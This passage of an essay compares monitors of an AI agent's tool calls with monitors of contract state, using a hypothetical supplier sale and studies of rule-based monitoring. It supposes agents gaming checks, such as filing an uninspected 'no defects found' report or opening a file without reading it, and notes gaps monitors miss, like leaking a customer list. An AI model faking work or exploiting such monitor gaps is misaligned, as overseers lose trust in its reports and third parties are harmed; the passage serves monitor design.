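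**The monitor misses harm that no clause covers.** If the agent pays the supplier on day 40 and emails the company's customer list to a stranger the same day, every duty in the sale is fulfilled and the monitor reports no problem. The parties could add a clause that forbids disclosure, but the monitor would need a record of the email, and nobody can write a clause for every possible harm. The customers whose details leaked are not parties to the contract. This objection is correct, and the only good answer is to use another monitor as well.

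**The monitor can accept a report of work that was never done.** Suppose the contract also requires the company to inspect the goods and file a report by day 15. The agent could file "no defects found" even if nobody has inspected the goods. The monitor would mark the duty as fulfilled, and the company would pay £500 for goods that might be broken.

Tool-call monitors have the same weakness. An agent could satisfy the rule about reading a file back by opening the file and ignoring its contents. The best remedy is to define fulfilment by evidence that is hard to produce without doing the work. An inspection report could require a warehouse employee's signature and the serial numbers from inside the crates, and a person could examine a random sample of reports. Duties such as "cooperate in good faith" will still need human judgement.

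Someone has to translate the contract into rules correctly, and the evacuation rule shows that a plausible translation can turn a duty into something else. Monitors of tool calls need translations too, so the risk of mistranslation is not a reason to prefer them. However, a wrong rule in the register would affect every order under the contract.

Language models may help write the rules. Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 translate a retail policy from plain English into Agent-C's rules. A Qwen3-8B agent scored the same under these rules as under human-written ones, although the generated rules contained some unnecessary checks. The comparison covers one policy and one agent, and it would not have revealed a misread deadline.

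A safer method is to test the rules on invented histories before anyone relies on them. For the sale, these should include a payment on day 45, a payment on day 46, a rejection on day 12 and an order that never arrives. Kekatos and colleagues generated random variations of their designed cases and found a serious defect that their hand-written tests had missed. Two parts of their system looked up the same permission under different names, so the monitor had refused all 33 legitimate requests to open a data channel. But tests do not catch a misunderstanding that the tester shares. If the same person writes the rules and the tests, and wrongly believes that the 30 days run from delivery, every test will pass despite the error.

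### Where someone still has to watch the actions

The two kinds of monitor fail in different places.

| What happens | Monitor of tool calls | Monitor of contract state |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never pays | Reports nothing, or an unfinished task when the session ends | Warns before day 45 and reports the violation afterwards |
| The agent requests a transfer and the bank declines it | May count the call as payment | Reports that the payment is missing |
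| An employee pays by hand | May report that the agent left the task unfinished | Reports fulfilment |
| The agent is about to pay a fraudster | Can block the transfer if a rule covers the recipient | Reports later that the supplier has not received the money |
| The agent opens another customer's order | Can block the call | Reports nothing |
| The agent accepts goods that nobody has inspected | Can require an earlier inspection call | Reports that the company must now pay |

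Action monitoring is necessary wherever the damage is hard to reverse, because it can stop a call before it takes effect. A supplier can wait three days for late bank records, but a company cannot wait until day 48 to learn that its agent has emptied the account. Action monitoring also helps explain a breach. The contract monitor can show that the company did not pay, but the company needs the agent's log to find out whether the model never called the payment tool, the tool failed or an employee cancelled the transfer.

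The company could also connect Agent-C to the contract register. Agent-C's rules can refer to the current state of the company's tools, so a developer could let them read from the register how much the company owes. One rule might require the agent to get an employee's approval before any transfer that would leave less in the account than the company owes. From day 15, this rule would stop the agent from spending the £500 on other purchases without approval. The register updates the sum, so nobody has to add a rule for each invoice.

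Kamath and colleagues have not tested such a link. They also assume that no other process changes the state Agent-C reads, but in the sale the bank, the carrier and the company's employees all change it. An employee could therefore spend the money between Agent-C's check and the agent's transfer. The company could avoid this by moving £500 on day 15 into a separate account that the agent can use only to pay this supplier.
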